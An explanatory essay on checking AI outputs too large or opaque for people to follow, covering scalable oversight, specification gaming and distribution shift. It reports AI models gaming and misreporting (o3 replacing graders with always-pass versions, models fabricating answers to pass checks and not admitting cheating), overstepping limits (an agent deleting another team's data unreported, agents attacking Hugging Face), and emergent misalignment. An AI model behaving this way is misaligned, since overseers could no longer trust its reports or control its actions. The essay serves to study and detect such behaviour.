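# Why automated systems fail in unexpected ways, and how to check outputs that people cannot follow

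## The problem of judging work that no reviewer can follow

Verifying an automated system's output, such as a number, a diagnosis, a design or a piece of code, means deciding whether to accept it. For most of the history of computing, a patient reviewer could read the whole output. That is now often impossible, because AI models write proofs, programs and research reports that are too long for anyone to read or that rest on ideas few people know. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, though people are still responsible for it. Bodkin and colleagues also note that Lisanne Bainbridge argued as early as 1983 that more automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because the overseers' skills decline.

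### Three outputs

Take three outputs that a reviewer might receive.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which he found with Anthropic's model Claude, consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. It came without an explanatory paper. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

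The large program is Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic, had Claude translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that many copies of the model worked for 11 days, writing about 1,300 lines a minute at their peak, and produced a single change that added more than a million lines. Sumner asks how anyone reviews a change that size, and describes three methods: running a test suite with a million assertions (statements of what the program must do), telling further copies of Claude to find faults, and fixing the process that wrote the code instead of patching the code by hand. The rewrite reached users on 20 August, in a release that Bun (2026) described as still not fully compatible with Node.js, the older system it aims to replace.

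In the research conclusion case, which is invented, a hospital group gives an AI agent (a model that can run programs and use tools by itself) five years of patient records and asks whether a new drug reduces readmissions. The agent writes its own analysis code, runs it, and returns a ten-page report with the conclusion that patients on the new drug came back 12% less often. Companies already delegate research to agents. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, people at the company still judge which results to pursue, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

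### Four questions that people run together

People arguing about AI output tend to switch between four questions that can have different answers: whether the output is correct, whether it does what people wanted, whether a sound process led to it, and whether a person can understand it.

The Riemann proof is correct, but nobody understood it when it came out. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that no human being could claim to understand such a document or to be responsible for it. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof and looked forward to work that would explain its ideas. The two statements agree about understanding and disagree only where the Association adds that no mathematician can confirm the proof with full certainty. Machine checks address that doubt about correctness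 far better than a human reading of 17 million lines could.

A readable argument can still be doubtful. In the same few days, Alessandro Masullo's 940-page, human-written draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis appeared. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

Work can also do what was asked without achieving its purpose. Sumner wanted to end a long run of crashes and memory leaks, but Claude's task was to translate the code mechanically, keeping Bun's behaviour the same and passing the same tests. A translation could do that and still keep the old leaks. Sumner was counting on Rust to prevent this, because its compiler rejects many memory errors that Zig's accepts. But it doesn't reject all of them. One piece of the new code compiled cleanly and looked plausible but would have released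 the same memory twice, an error that a reviewing copy of Claude caught.

The process can be flawed even when the conclusion is true. Suppose the hospital's new drug does cut readmissions, but the agent found its 12% by trying forty ways of grouping the patients and reporting the best one. If the drug did nothing, and each grouping had a 5% chance of showing an effect by luck, the chance that at least one of forty independent groupings would show an effect is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. The report therefore gives almost no reason to believe its conclusion, and the hospital would be unwise to trust the agent's next report.

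### Where a model's methods come from

Today's language models are neural networks. A neural network of this kind takes in text and performs a very long series of simple arithmetic operations to give a probability for each possible next fragment of a word. The result depends on the network's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. In the first stage of training, a program feeds the network a stretch of text and checks the probability *p* that the network gave to the fragment that actually came next. The error is −log *p*, which is zero if *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The program then calculates the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

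This produces a model that predicts text well but is not yet a useful assistant, so developers add reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and a similar adjustment makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from running tests on code or from checking the final answer to a mathematics problem against a known one. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), says that when the aim is good conduct, the scorer is usually another AI model applying a written set of principles.

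No one writes the methods that an AI system uses to prove theorems or translate programs. Pachocki calls AI "grown more than designed". Developers can print out every weight, but a single weight means nothing alone, because it helps process many kinds of input and each skill depends on a great many weights. Researchers have found small mechanisms inside these networks. Pachocki compares that work to neuroscience, which has explained many parts of the brain but not the whole. Users of commercial models usually cannot even see the weights.

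Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights according to a score, even if that score doesn't match what the developers wanted. The instruction, score or test that a system has to satisfy is called its *specification*. It nearly always contains a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real aim, such as passed tests for working code. A system can do well on the proxy and badly on the aim, which researchers call specification gaming. Some aims also lack a good proxy. According to Pachocki, current training methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to quantify.

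### Why an output can be hard to follow

Sometimes reviewers can't follow work simply because it is too long. A person reading one line of the Riemann proof every second, eight hours a day, would need 590 days to finish. Bun's million new lines would take about 35 days at that speed, which is much too fast to understand them. Bodkin and colleagues argue that volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight well before AI produces work that experts can't understand, and they quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Work this long calls for automated checks of every line, or for reading a sample.

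Some of the proof's length is unnecessary. Alpöge first said the written version ran to over 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke. It is about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge guesses that most of it is unnecessary (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). By 25 November a group at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite the Lean version in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. Explaining the proof has been slower. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide that a University of Waterloo mathematician wrote with several AI models, makes the result depend on thirteen intermediate statements, none of which it fully proves. The Lean code contains the missing arguments, but they still have to be turned into mathematics that a person can read.

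Other outputs can be followed by an expert, but not by the person who has to judge them. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who told Quanta Magazine that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A hospital manager may be unable to tell whether the agent properly accounted for the new drug having gone mostly to younger patients, but a statistician could. Reviewers who lack the expertise can get help from a specialist, or from an AI assistant that splits the work into smaller pieces or points to likely mistakes.

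Time and expertise don't help a reviewer when the reasoning behind the work was never written down. *AI Now Writing Code That Humans Can't Even Understand* (Tangermann, 2026) relays an account from Jordan Nanos of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who watched OpenAI engineers scroll through an AI-written kernel, a small program that controls how a graphics chip does its calculations. The engineers knew the hardware and the underlying concepts well, but they could not say what the code did line by line, although it ran fast and gave correct results. This is only one visitor's impression, but in *Farewell to human readable code* (MIT CSAIL, 2026), the computer scientist Nir Shavit predicts that such code will become normal as models learn to optimise instead of imitate. He compares it to chess and Go programs, which began by imitating people and then, once they trained by playing against themselves,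 made moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. A model's written reasoning could help reviewers follow some of this work, but Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models are becoming much smarter even when they write no reasoning. Without it, reviewers are left with testing how the output behaves or studying the network that produced it.

### When checking is easier than producing

A *verifier* is the person, program or model that decides whether an output is correct. Verification is feasible because checking an output can be far easier than producing it. One multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but finding those factors from 8,051 alone takes a search, and the difference in difficulty grows as the numbers get longer. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike holds that checking is easier than producing in many domains. Spectators can see who is winning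 a match they could never play in. A programmer who is told which input makes which line fail can confirm the bug much more easily than find it. Leike grants some exceptions, such as that signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature.

The three outputs differ a lot in how easily they can be checked. Software can check every step of the Riemann proof. One failing test proves a fault in Bun, but a million passing assertions don't show how it behaves in situations nobody thought to test. The hospital report may well be harder to check than to produce. Rerunning the agent's code takes minutes, but finding out whether the drug caused the difference could take a clinical trial lasting years. Leike claims that academic research is easier to evaluate than to generate. That seems right for mistakes a critic can point to in the text, but much less clear for claims about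 the world that can't be checked from the text alone.

*Scalable oversight* is the research field that deals with work reviewers cannot follow. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) credits the term to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, where it meant making effective use of the limited time people have to oversee AI training. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) moved the emphasis from time to ability, defining the problem as supervising a system that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. The term now also covers methods that let a weaker overseer judge or train a more capable system. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) sorts these methods into splitting a task into easier parts, having a strong model give feedback and criticism, and having models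 debate each other.

Testing such a method is awkward because someone has to know the right answer. Bowman and colleagues had ordinary people work with an AI model on tasks that specialists could do but that ordinary people and the model could not. People who chatted with the unreliable model did substantially better than either the model or unaided people. Leike points out that this design only works for tasks where trustworthy experts exist, and proposes planting errors instead. Researchers would insert a subtle flaw into a real answer, show reviewers either the original or the flawed version at random, and count how often they find the flaw with and without help.

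Results so far do not justify much confidence in oversight when the overseer is much weaker than the system. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) modelled oversight as a set of games between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. When the system was 400 points ahead on a scale similar to chess ratings, the estimated success rate of oversight was 51.7% in a debate game but only 10.0% in a game about backdoors hidden in code, and the rates fell further against stronger systems. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using these protocols in production. Sumner used a similar but cruder method on Bun, setting copies of a model to attack each other's code.

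A reviewer should first ask how the output could be wrong. The system might have met its stated target but missed the purpose, or it might work in testing and fail in use. The next step is the easiest check, looking for something a program can confirm directly, such as whether two factors multiply to 8,051 or whether the output passes a set of tests. If the claim can be stated in formal logic, a machine-checked proof covers every case, but few claims about hospitals can be stated that way. For those, other AI systems can look for errors and the reviewer can judge what they find. Any written reasoning from the model may show how it reached its answer, and researchers with access to the network can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. People read slowly and miss things, so they should read only where the other checks have left specific doubts. The hospital still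 has to decide how many cases without a failure are enough to act on.

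## Systems that meet the stated target and miss its purpose

Specification gaming begins when a designer chooses a score as a proxy for the system's purpose. An optimisation process then searches for high scores, either by adjusting a model's weights over many attempts or by having the model try one approach after another. For most attempts, the score reflects how well the purpose was met. But the search covers far more possibilities than the designer considered, and a few of them score highly without achieving the purpose. Because the process selects only by score, it favours these as much as real successes. When the score is a training reward, researchers call this reward hacking, though many now use that term for any cheating on a scored task.

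*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes two of the best-known examples, which DeepMind researchers collected in 2020. In the first, designers wanted an AI system to finish a boat race, but it could score by collecting power-ups, so it drove the boat in circles to collect them. In the second, a simulated claw had to grab a ball, and a human observer judged whether it succeeded. The claw learned to hover in front of the ball so that it appeared to the observer to be holding it. Human approval, like the game score, is a proxy for the intended result, and training on it can reward a system for appearing to succeed.

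METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025 by an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that the boat's controller had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game stood for, so it could not have recognised that it was doing anything wrong. Modern language models do have such knowledge. When METR asked OpenAI's o3 whether a cheating plan it had just produced fitted the user's intention, o3 answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, o3 reliably defended what it had done. A reviewer doesn't have to settle what the model understood. NIST, the US standards institute, counts any solution that violates the evaluator's intent as cheating, because the test may then no longer measure what the evaluator thinks it does.

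### What selection does to a score's errors

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Suppose each candidate solution has a true value *V* and a score *S* = *V* + *E*, where *E* is the scorer's error. *V* and *E* are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, so each averages 0 and falls between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. The score is then a decent proxy for the true value, with a correlation of about 0.71 between them. Suppose we now generate 1,000 candidates and keep the one with the highest score.

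The variances of *V* and *E* add up to 2, so the score's standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24, so the winning score averages about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. Because *V* and *E* have the same distribution and are added with equal weight, each accounts for half of any given total on average. The winner's true value is therefore about 2.3, half its score. That is better than a candidate picked at random, whose true value averages 0, but worse than the best candidate in the pool, whose true value is about 3.2.

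When errors are normally distributed, searching more candidates keeps finding better ones, because large errors are extremely rare. The top scorer among a million candidates has a score of about 6.9 and a true value of about 3.4. A candidate could score 10 with a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or with a true value of 0 and an error of 10. The normal density is proportional to e^(−x²/2), so the relative likelihoods are e⁻²⁵ for the even split and e⁻⁵⁰ for the pure error, which makes the even split about 72 billion times more likely.

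If the error instead has a heavy tail, the density of a large error *x* falls only as 1/*x*³. The even split then has a relative likelihood of e^(−12.5)/5³, against 1/10³ for the pure error, so the pure error is about 34,000 times likelier. At very high scores, the likelihood of the required error hardly changes across the usual range of *V*, so the score carries almost no information about *V*. The winner's expected true value shrinks towards the average of 0, roughly as 3/*s* for a winning score of *s*, so searching harder raises the winning score but yields worse candidates. The table gives the winner's average true value, using Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom for the heavy-tailed error.

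| Candidates searched | True value of winner, normal error | True value of winner, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.004 |

Automated graders can easily have errors of the second kind. A grader might misjudge most programs only slightly, but give full marks to a program that finds the file of correct answers, regardless of its quality. A program that interferes with the clock can appear to run instantly. Such exploits may be rare among random attempts, but reinforcement learning makes an exploit more likely once it has scored well, so the arithmetic probably understates the problem. The hospital agent made the same kind of selection when it tried forty ways of grouping patients and reported the largest effect. If the drug did nothing, that effect was entirely error.

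### A reward that favoured goblins

A flawed reward can also produce a habit that nobody thought to test for. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found the cause. After GPT-5.1's launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, which did not look especially alarming. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and the company noticed that it was concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

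OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style, but had not noticed that the reward also slightly favored goblins. When the company compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without the creature words, those with the words tended to score higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of the creatures grew by nearly the same proportion in samples without that personality. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop contributed, in which the reward made creature words more common, developers reused some of the model's outputs as training examples, and later training made the words more common still. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5, which used the words more than GPT-5.4 did even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI retired the personality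 in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so its coding tool needed an instruction to mention the creatures less.

Mentions of goblins are easy to notice and count. If a reward had slightly favoured statistical methods that give tidy results, that preference could have spread in the same way, but a hospital manager reading the agent's report would have seen no strange word to alert them to it.

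### Measuring how often models do it

Counting cases of gaming requires recognising them, which is often hard. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, avoided this problem by building eight settings in which a particular behaviour reveals gaming.

In a data-entry setting, the model has to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. According to the prompt, a program will check only that every task has an answer in roughly the right format. A model games the setting if it invents an answer that passes the check and submits it without reporting the missing description. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for instance, read the checking program and made up a summary of an article that did not exist.

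In a customer service setting, the model must end every conversation by sharing a link where the customer can rate it. Some simulated customers are friendly and others are belligerent. The gaming rate is how much more often the model leaves out the link for the belligerent ones. If it omitted the link in 30% of belligerent conversations and 10% of friendly ones, its gaming rate would be 20%. Subtracting the friendly rate removes omissions caused by ordinary error, which would affect both groups alike.

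Two coding settings, one easy and one hard, include a test that expects a wrong answer. A program that solves the stated problem fails this test, so a program that passes every test was fitted to the tests. The other settings involve an email assistant that can hide a message recommending its replacement, a sales agent that can reach its quota by logging invalid sales, and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

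Every leading model that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did it most and the Claude models least. To see whether reinforcement learning contributes, the researchers compared four pairs of openly available models, each with one model from before training to reason through problems and one from after. The later model gamed more in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. These rises are relative, so a starting rate of 10% would become 13.2% or 27%. The 32% rise came from a pair whose earlier model had already learned from other models' written reasoning, and the other three pairs rose by at least 56%. Gaming rose by 301% on average in the coding settings, compared with 43% in the others. Much of this training uses coding problems, which could explain the difference.

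This is good evidence that the training increases gaming, but it doesn't show how. Some of the earlier models struggled to get far enough in the harder settings to game anything, so part of the rise may come from greater ability. The training might also have rewarded actual exploits, or taught a general style of reasoning that leads to them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not separate these explanations because they had no access to the leading models' training data. Allowing more reasoning had a weaker effect. All six models tested gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error.

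The researchers also tried two remedies. The first allowed the model to give up on an impossible task. In data entry, where the model could skip the unsolvable item, this cut gaming to below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. It worked less well in the coding settings. The second remedy told the model not to use the specific exploit under study. This brought gaming close to zero in the sales setting, but again made less difference in coding. The test also overstates how well this remedy would work in practice, since people who write instructions for real work rarely know which exploits to forbid.

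*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses that last difficulty by planting detectable loopholes in an existing set of programming tasks. Software can then count instances of cheating without relying on a person's or another model's judgement. Researchers can also use the design to test whether a general warning prevents exploits that the warning doesn't mention.

### Asking a model not to cheat

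An obvious way to try to stop a model from cheating is to ask it not to. In its June 2025 post, METR reported an experiment with o3 on one programming task where the model often cheated. It ran the task 20 times with each of five prompts and counted how often o3's first response included a plan to cheat. With the original prompt, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%. Adding either "Please do not reward hack" or a message saying that the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease lowered it to 70%. When METR asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended, the rate was 95%. Rogero reprints these results.

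With only 20 runs per prompt, chance alone could move these figures by almost 20 points in either direction. The experiment rules out a large benefit from asking, but it is not evidence that mentioning the designer made matters worse. This task was also not typical. o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs across one large set of METR's tasks. It was more than 43 times as likely to cheat on a second, harder set, perhaps because it could read the whole scoring program there.

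Newer models respond better to warnings, though unevenly. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 hacking exercises, once under each of three prompts, and audited all 1,518 runs. Cheating fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% with the harshest warning, which listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. But four models cheated more when warned, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from looking up answers on the web to probing the test equipment. With no warning, models passed 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so the pass rate overstated their performance by more than half.

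Sometimes the instruction is at fault. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment that told OpenAI's Astra model it was being evaluated on "your ability to play chess" and gave it an environment containing a strong chess program. Astra used the program in all 20 games and never disclosed it. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out by its own thinking, Astra used the program in none of five games. The sample is small, but the difference is large. A model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability, and some apparent cheating is probably a reading of the instructions that their writer didn't foresee. Astra's failure to disclose the program is harder to excuse, because someone who saw only the 19 wins and one draw would have badly misjudged how well it plays.

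### Current rates, and whether capability raises them

The most recent broad comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary agent tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted 9,100 megabytes of data that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

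| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The order near the top is uncertain. Gray Swan repeated each variant only five times, and Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be luck. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

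Cheating rates for similar models vary between tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on AISI's hacking exercises. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. A cheating rate depends on the tasks as well as the model, so a low rate on Gray Swan's scenarios doesn't show that the rate will be low on a company's own work.

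Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more, and Rogero collects the conflicting results. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that more capable models generally cheat more, except among GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of impossible coding tasks, showed the same general trend, but its exception was Claude models. SpecBench, a benchmark of long programming projects, suggested that more capable models cheat less. AISI found no clear trend and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. Gray Swan's figures support AISI's conclusion, since Claude Opus 5.5 and the Gemini 4 models cheat far less than their companies' earlier models in the same table.

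Differences in task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. A more capable model can find more exploits, but it can also solve more of a fixed set of tasks without them. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that behaved well on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions. If this holds generally, the risk of cheating is greatest on tasks at the limit of a model's ability, where reviewers are also least able to follow its work.

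People disagree less about how sophisticated the cheating has become. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often on METR's software tasks that METR didn't consider the results a robust measure of the model's ability. In July, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests the agents had been given. A model that learns to game its training can also start to misbehave more widely, but even a model whose only goal is a good mark can mislead the person relying on its work.

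### What a reviewer can look for

A score that seems too high for the effort involved is a reason to check how the system got it. METR once asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The program searched the computer's memory for the answer the grader had already calculated, returned it, and disabled the mechanism the grader needed to time it properly, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. METR looked for more cases by inspecting unusually high scores and, separately, by having another model read the records of each run. On one collection of runs from an older Claude model, inspecting high scores found three real cases and the other model found four, but only two cases were found by both methods. Both also raised many false alarms. Inspecting high scores doesn't work when a task is only passed or failed, because an exploit gets the same mark as an honest solution.

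Special-casing often leaves traces in code, such as a value that appears in the tests but not in the problem, or a branch that runs only for a test's exact input. A reviewer who can't read the code can use a method from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues and include a test whose expected answer is wrong. Code that solves the actual problem will fail this test, and a good agent will say that the test looks mistaken. If the code passes, the reviewer should stop trusting its other passes too.

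Some systems change the grader instead of the tests. In METR's runs, o3 replaced the operation that compares two results with one that always reported a match, and on another task it replaced the evaluator with a version that always returned success. Reviewers can guard against this mechanically by keeping a clean copy of the tests and the grading program where the system can't write to it, running the final output against that copy, and comparing the two versions of every test file. For a change as large as Bun's million lines, this is much less work than reading the code, and it shows whether the tests that passed are the ones people wrote.

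Test designers also need to keep agents from looking up answers that are already public. NIST notes that when a test uses bugs from real software, the fixes already exist in later versions, where an agent may be able to find them. Rogero reports that Cursor had a model examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at such repairs, and the model judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. A user who only wants the bug fixed may not mind, but those successes are weak evidence of how well the agent will repair a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

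Asking the system whether it cheated is less useful. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left it out too.

The most general check is to score the output again on cases the system has never seen. In the arithmetic above, a winner that scored 4.6 under normal errors would score about 2.3 on a second test with fresh errors. With heavy-tailed errors and 1,000 candidates, a typical winner scores about 27 the first time and averages about 0.1 the second. The hospital would hold back one year of patient records, have the agent choose its final grouping and method before anyone opens those records, and see whether the 12% reduction appears again. A second test helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. Someone watching the claw from the same spot would be fooled with every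 new ball, and would find out only by moving to the side.

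## Systems that pass their tests and fail in use

Even if nothing gamed its score, a system can do well on every case its makers examine and then fail in use on kinds of cases they never tried. A difference between the conditions of training or testing and the conditions of use is called a *distribution shift*. New test cases don't guard against it if they come from the same place as the old ones. The hospital group could hold back a year of its own records, find the 12% reduction again, and still be wrong about patients at another hospital.

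### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer right. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues looked for shortcuts in 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and one in Indiana. They trained neural networks on scans from NIH, Mount Sinai or both to detect pneumonia, and tested them on patients whose scans were not used in training. They used the Indiana scans only for testing.

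The table gives the probability that a network scored a random scan with pneumonia higher than a random scan without it. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

| Training scans | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
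| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals' scans got its high score of 0.931 from comparing patients across hospitals. Within either hospital, it did about as well as the network trained on that hospital alone. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's scans and only 1.2% of NIH's, so about 91% of the pneumonia scans came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others from NIH. Given a random pair of scans, one with pneumonia and one without, a rule that ignores the images and ranks every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan gives the right order 73% of the time and the wrong order 2% of the time. In the other 25%, both scans come from the same hospital, and random guessing gets half of those right. The rule should therefore score about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule.

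To use this rule, a network must recognise the hospital. The researchers trained another network to do that, and it identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the scans from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image, but cropping it out would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH scan were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

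Zech and colleagues also tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the misleading scores. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals but 0.641 in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana scans showed pneumonia, so the size of the drop there is uncertain. But the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is much too large to be luck, and someone who tested only at the first two hospitals would have chosen the network that did worse in Indiana.

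These networks are old, and their accuracy is little guide to that of current ones. But any system that learns from pooled records can still fail in the same way, and testing at a new site doesn't always reveal the problem. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many scans with that diagnosis also show a tube. A network that relied on the tubes could score well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. To catch this, a reviewer would have to score the network separately on patients without tubes.

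### Keeping the skill but pursuing the wrong aim

When a system acts instead of labelling, a shortcut can become its goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left of each level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points (10), so the score matched the designers' aim. The computer-generated levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

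This is *goal misgeneralisation*: under new conditions, the system keeps its skill but pursues the wrong aim. An agent that had lost its skill would have died or got stuck. To make the distinction exact, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. The first supposes that the agent is pursuing some reward *R*. It averages the probability of the path over all the rewards the agent might be pursuing, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand:

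p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | *R*) × prior(*R*)

Under the second explanation, the agent is a mechanism with no aim, and p_device(τ) is the path's average probability across such mechanisms. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward and p_agent is, on average, greater than p_device. In CoinRun, "go right" explains the path much better than aimless movement does.

A system that skilfully pursues the wrong aim can be harder for a reviewer to spot than one that has lost its skill, which usually crashes or produces nonsense. In another of the experiments, the agent earned points for opening chests, which each needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so it made sense to collect every one. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent still tended to collect them all before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

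Varying the training conditions helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. But designers can't easily know in advance how much variety is enough. In a maze game, an agent trained to find cheese near the top right corner kept relying on location until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large. Designers also have to think of the right thing to vary. CoinRun's levels already differed in many ways, but none of these separated the coin from the end of the level.

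The hospital's agent could have a similar fault. If its practice problems always contained a real effect, it would have earned the same marks for finding an effect as for finding the truth. To check which it learned to do, the hospital can randomly shuffle the record of which patients received the drug and give the agent the altered data. Shuffling removes any real link between the drug and readmissions, so an agent that keeps reporting reductions is not measuring what the drug does.

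### Narrow training that spreads

Training a model on one task can also change its behaviour far outside that task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave language models further training on examples of insecure code. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming, for instance by claiming that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. One explanation is that the model learns to play a generally malicious character, since such a character would also write insecure code.

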